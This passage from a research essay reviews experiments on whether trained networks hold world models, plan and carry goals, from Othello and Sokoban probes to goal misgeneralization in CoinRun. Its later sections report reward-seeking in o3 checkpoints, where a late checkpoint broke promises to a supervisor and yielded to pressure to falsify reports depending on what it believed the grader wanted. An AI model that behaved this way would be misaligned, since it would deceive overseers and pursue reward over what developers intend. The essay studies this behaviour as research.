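1. No system of this size could perform as well on these tasks without comparing the predicted results of its actions. To test this, researchers could build rivals of the same size that cannot look ahead, and run them in situations unlike those in training. They could also test the trained system directly, by altering its internal prediction for one action and checking whether its choice changes accordingly.

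2. The comparison ranks results by what happens in the world, and not by how accurate a forecast is or how closely an action resembles what a person would do. The test is to find situations where the most human-like action and the most effective one differ, and see which the system takes.

3. The ranking depends on an internal state that represents an outcome. If so, changing that state should make the system pursue a different outcome with about the same skill. If the change only makes the system clumsier, the state was probably part of its general ability.

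4. Training produced the content of that state, and no user or designer entered it. Researchers can vary the instructions, reverse them or remove them, and check whether the system still pursues the same outcome. They would also have to check that the outcome isn't written into the surrounding software.

5. The state keeps its content and its influence in new situations. The test must separate features that always occurred together in training, as being a door and being red did for the agent whose training mazes had only red doors. If the system seeks doors in some new mazes and red objects in others, with no consistent pattern, it has not carried a single goal out of training.

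## What the results predict about AI systems, and what has been measured

Experiments on trained networks have tested parts of these premises, though seldom with the theorems in mind. Such experiments can refute the claim that trained systems come close enough to a theorem's assumptions for its conclusion to hold roughly, but they can't refute the theorem itself. The table lists four predictions that people might draw from the results or from arguments built on them, but only the first follows closely from the proofs.

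| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that succeed at longer and more varied tasks have more accurate world models, with gaps where no task tested them | Theorems that recover a model from an agent's choices | Competence broadens but the recoverable model gets no better |
| Systems with varied tasks choose actions by predicting the results | The argument that planning saves space | Altering the internal predictions leaves the choices unchanged |
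| Systems that do equally well in training can pursue different outcomes elsewhere | The theorems take the goal as given | Good performance in training reliably brings the intended goal with it |
| Language models become more agent-like as their outputs affect their inputs more | Active inference | Among equally skilled models, a tighter loop brings no more steering |

### World models and their gaps

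Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board, in which placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move from the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. The network was never given the board or the rules, but more than 99.9% of its predictions were legal. The researchers then trained a second network without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves in those games, so it had not simply memorised its training data.

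Small neural networks, used as probes, read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26% before the transformer was trained. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a disc on the internal board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions differed from the legal moves in the new position by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

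So the network had a model and used it. But it was predicting players who moved at random, and its task didn't involve winning, so it resembles the forecaster more than the planner. The experiment found no goal. The regulator theorems don't apply either, since the network regulates nothing. The closest formal result is in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, whose agents bet on what they will observe and therefore need to distinguish histories that lead to different observations.

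In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in such models. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions included many nonexistent streets. When detours affected 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random wandering formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because the wandering showed them many more wrong turns.

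This fits the first prediction well. Efficient routes seldom pass through the places that a driver reaches by mistake, so training on them rarely covers what to do there. The same paper found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves and one trained on tournament games often did not. But the second network was trained on far fewer games, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

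A network can also predict well without learning the law behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but the formulas that best described its outputs were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

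Predicting orbits doesn't require knowledge of forces, so this result isn't a counterexample to the theorems. Kepler's ellipses describe a planet's path without using force, but they can't predict what would happen if the star suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's law implies that a planet in a circular orbit would barely escape. A training task that included such events would test whether a network had learned about forces. The result does count against the looser belief that accurate prediction alone leads a network to the deepest available explanation.

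Language model agents also have partial maps. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate to a goal on a grid, and trained probes on its internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly matched this map. This match is weaker evidence than the Othello result, where altering the map changed the model's predictions.

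To test the first prediction directly, researchers could train networks of the same size on goals of increasing depth and variety, recover a transition function from each network's choices, and compare the errors. The recovery experiment by Richens and colleagues used much of this design, but their agents contained a transition model from the start. The same study could check another prediction, from *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and store only what those tests require, they should draw the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. Ordinary training does not stop networks from storing more than the tests require, so finding two networks that drew different distinctions would be only weak evidence against this prediction.

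### Planning inside a network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free network that had learned to solve Sokoban with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. Networks of this type solve more puzzles if they get extra time before their first move. That looks like planning, but it could have another cause.

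Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes predicted both much better from the network's internal activity than from the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In many examples the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

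The researchers then tried to change the agent's route. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in another 200, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long path. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and a directional pattern to start the agent or the box on the long path. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long path, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

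| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's path, probe patterns | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The alteration shows that the network's internal forecast of its own route helps determine the route it takes. Behaviour alone could not have shown this, because a table of a planner's stored decisions would produce the same choices in familiar conditions. Probes alone would not have been enough either, since the network might not use the information they detect.

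The patterns could be local cues ("don't step here") rather than parts of a plan. That would explain why the agent avoids the short path, but it explains less well why the remaining arrows change to form a different complete route in the paper's examples. The evidence that the network evaluates routes by their consequences is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples.

No theorem predicted this result. Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, but some pushes in Sokoban can't be undone, and the network doesn't take a goal as input. The argument that planning saves space fits better, because the network had to solve puzzles it had never seen. The experiment supports step 3 of the inference, at least for this network, but not step 4. The alteration changed the route but not the destination, so it remains unclear whether any internal state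 represents "boxes on targets" as the result to achieve. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained model-free recurrent networks to survive in simulated arenas where they had to explore and remember where food was. The networks developed orderly exploration, a memory for several features of each food patch, and implicit planning. The theorems about partly hidden environments give a reason to expect the memory but not the planning.

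Language models plan too, at least over short spans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. Suppressing that representation made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and inserting a representation of "green" made it write a line ending in "green".

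This counts as a stored goal, but a tiny one. The poem's first line triggers it, and it has no use after the second line is finished, so it falls well short of what step 4 requires.

### Which goal a network learns

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

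The third prediction therefore holds in at least one clear case. No theorem about regulators is needed to explain it, because seeking the coin and running to the end of the level were indistinguishable during training, as with the red doors in the earlier maze example. The experiment reveals only an as-if goal. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" both describe what the agent did, and the researchers did not show that any internal state represented either.

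The same paper included agents that were trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found 11 channels, each a grid of internal values covering the maze, that tracked the location of the cheese. They could partly control where the agent went by altering these channels. The agent headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the top right corner in others.

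This is much closer to a stored goal, but the alteration may have changed either what the agent was seeking or only its information about where the cheese was. A person who wants cheese but is wrong about where it is would also walk to an empty corner. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to make the agent seek a different object while its information about the cheese stayed correct.

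### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes measuring goal-directedness by comparing two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other that it pursues a given goal with some degree of error. Suppose a controller can either cool an aisle or warm it, and it cools the aisle 90% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "keep it cool" also gives cooling a 90% chance. This prediction leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each choice, while the random one leaves 1 bit, so the controller scores the difference, 0.53 bits. A controller that always cooled the aisle would score 1 bit.

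The score is useful for comparing systems on the same choices, but it measures only how far a system behaves as if it had a goal. If the action that cools the aisle also makes the most noise, the controller gets the same score for the goal "make noise". The measure draws on methods for inferring goals from behaviour and does not depend on the good regulator theorem or the free energy principle.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. In one task, a model has to measure blocks with an unreliable instrument and then build the tallest tower it can. The researchers tested the component skills separately, worked out how well the model could do by combining them, and compared this with its actual performance. A model that can estimate heights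 well from many measurements, but takes only a few when building the tower, falls short because it doesn't fully use a skill it has.

Most of the models, since surpassed by newer ones, did not use their abilities fully. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts had only a moderate effect. Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities separates goal-directedness from ability better than a success rate does. But the prompt supplies the goal, so a high score would show that a model uses its abilities fully to follow instructions, not that it has a goal of its own.

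Wilson and colleagues hope to measure agency with a technique from computational psychiatry, in which researchers build a simulated agent that reproduces a patient's symptoms and identify the parameters that explain them. Applied to a trained network, the technique would give the preferences of the simulated agent that behaves most like the network. These preferences are only as-if goals until someone finds a corresponding state inside the network. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore calls for research on how to locate and control goal representations, as well as measure them.

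### Beliefs about the grader

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models uses an automated grader to score their outputs. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

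The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but avoided showing AI models complying, so that the copies could not imitate them. The researchers did not state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They always gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

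To check the method, the researchers built three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each favouring the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exceptions were three of the four coding tests, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences increased over training. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training. That makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

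Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Belief: grader rewards finishing the task | Belief: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
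|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In a second scenario, which pressured the model to falsify reports, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly than the early one.

This is better evidence than a record of behaviour, because the researchers changed a belief and the actions changed as a result. A system that seeks the grader's approval should change course when it gets new information about what wins approval, as happened here. But the researchers did not change a goal or locate an internal state that represents approval as the outcome to bring about, so the experiment supports a well-tested as-if goal. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for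 its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

Other work has come closer to finding a stored state. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5's internal activity against its representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model uses that representation. Its reward might have fallen because the steering weakened a goal of gaining the grader's approval, or because it removed information about what the grader was checking. Redirecting the model to a different target without reducing its skill would be more convincing evidence of a stored goal.

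Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but the effect did not appear. The effect may depend a good deal on what the training rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests, and measured the average shift towards the grader's preference in one style choice. The shift was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

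### What training makes more common

The prediction that reward-seeking would grow came from an argument about training, not from a theorem about regulators. Working out what the grader scores highly and then doing it is a good way to earn reward under almost any scoring rule. Researchers have begun to express such arguments mathematically. Unlike selection theorems, which concern what success requires, this work concerns which features become more common during training.

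*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology and describes how the average value of a trait changes under selection. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs mention the grader, and a training step makes each of those outputs 10% more likely. The others must become 2.5% less likely to keep the total at 100%, so the share that mention the grader rises to 22%. The increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which each output's probability changes. The trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it directly, because outputs that mention the grader may also have other features that help them pass more tests. The paper therefore recommends that developers monitor traits they are not trying to change.

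Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework that splits the change in a trait into separate training pressures. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model.

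Suppose, for illustration, that each training update doubles the odds of every strategy that earns reward in the environment it uses. A local habit earns reward in only one environment, while "do what the grader rewards" earns it in all of them but starts a million times rarer. After 30 updates in a single environment, both have doubled 30 times, so the general strategy is still a million times rarer. With three updates in each of ten environments, each local habit doubles three times and the general strategy doubles 30 times. The general strategy gains a factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million, on each habit and ends up about 134 times as common. In real training, a strategy can gain only when the model happens to try it, so a very rare one may never become more common.

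This work could eventually supply a reason to expect one goal more than another, which is part of what the regulator theorems leave out. For now, the traits it studies are mostly patterns in what a model outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* defines a trait as a general input-output property, which is at best evidence that a model behaves as if it had a goal. Developers could test the central prediction, that reward-seeking increases with the variety of training environments, by varying the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed.

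### Tightening the loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) applied active inference to language models in *Predictive Minds*. They argued that the models of that time fitted the theory in most respects but had only a weak connection between what they wrote and what they later observed. Some of the models' text reached the web and then the training data of later models, but slowly and in small amounts. The paper gave reasons to expect this connection to tighten soon, with possible consequences including greater self-awareness and a drive to reduce prediction errors by changing the world.

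Suppose a model forecasts the temperature of a server aisle, and an operator uses the forecast to set the fans. If the model forecasts 22°C, the operator holds the aisle at exactly 22°C. If it forecasts 24°C, the aisle ends up at 23°C, 24°C or 25°C with equal probability. The lowest possible average surprisal is zero in the first case and ln 3 = 1.10 nats in the second. A system that reduced its prediction errors by any means would therefore forecast 22°C, even if another temperature were better for the servers. Training on a fixed record of past temperatures doesn't reward this behavior, because the model's outputs cannot change the record.

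A system whose outputs affect its future inputs may not steer those inputs unless training rewards it for the effects of doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their later results by changing the situations they would face. It found that adding an outer training process, which selected among learners by their results, could lead them to do this.

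Since 2023, developers have greatly tightened the feedback loop between language models' actions and what they observe. Models now run programs, read the results and act again, and reinforcement learning adjusts them according to how their actions turn out. But no published experiment appears to have tightened the loop by degrees while holding skill and the training objective fixed. The growth of reward-seeking during the o3 run is consistent with what Kulveit and colleagues expected, but reinforcement learning explains it without reference to free energy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let a model choose between a predictable result that earns nothing and an unpredictable one that earns reward. They would have to specify the model's supposed preferences beforehand, because an analyst who could add the reward to those preferences afterwards could fit active inference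 to either choice.
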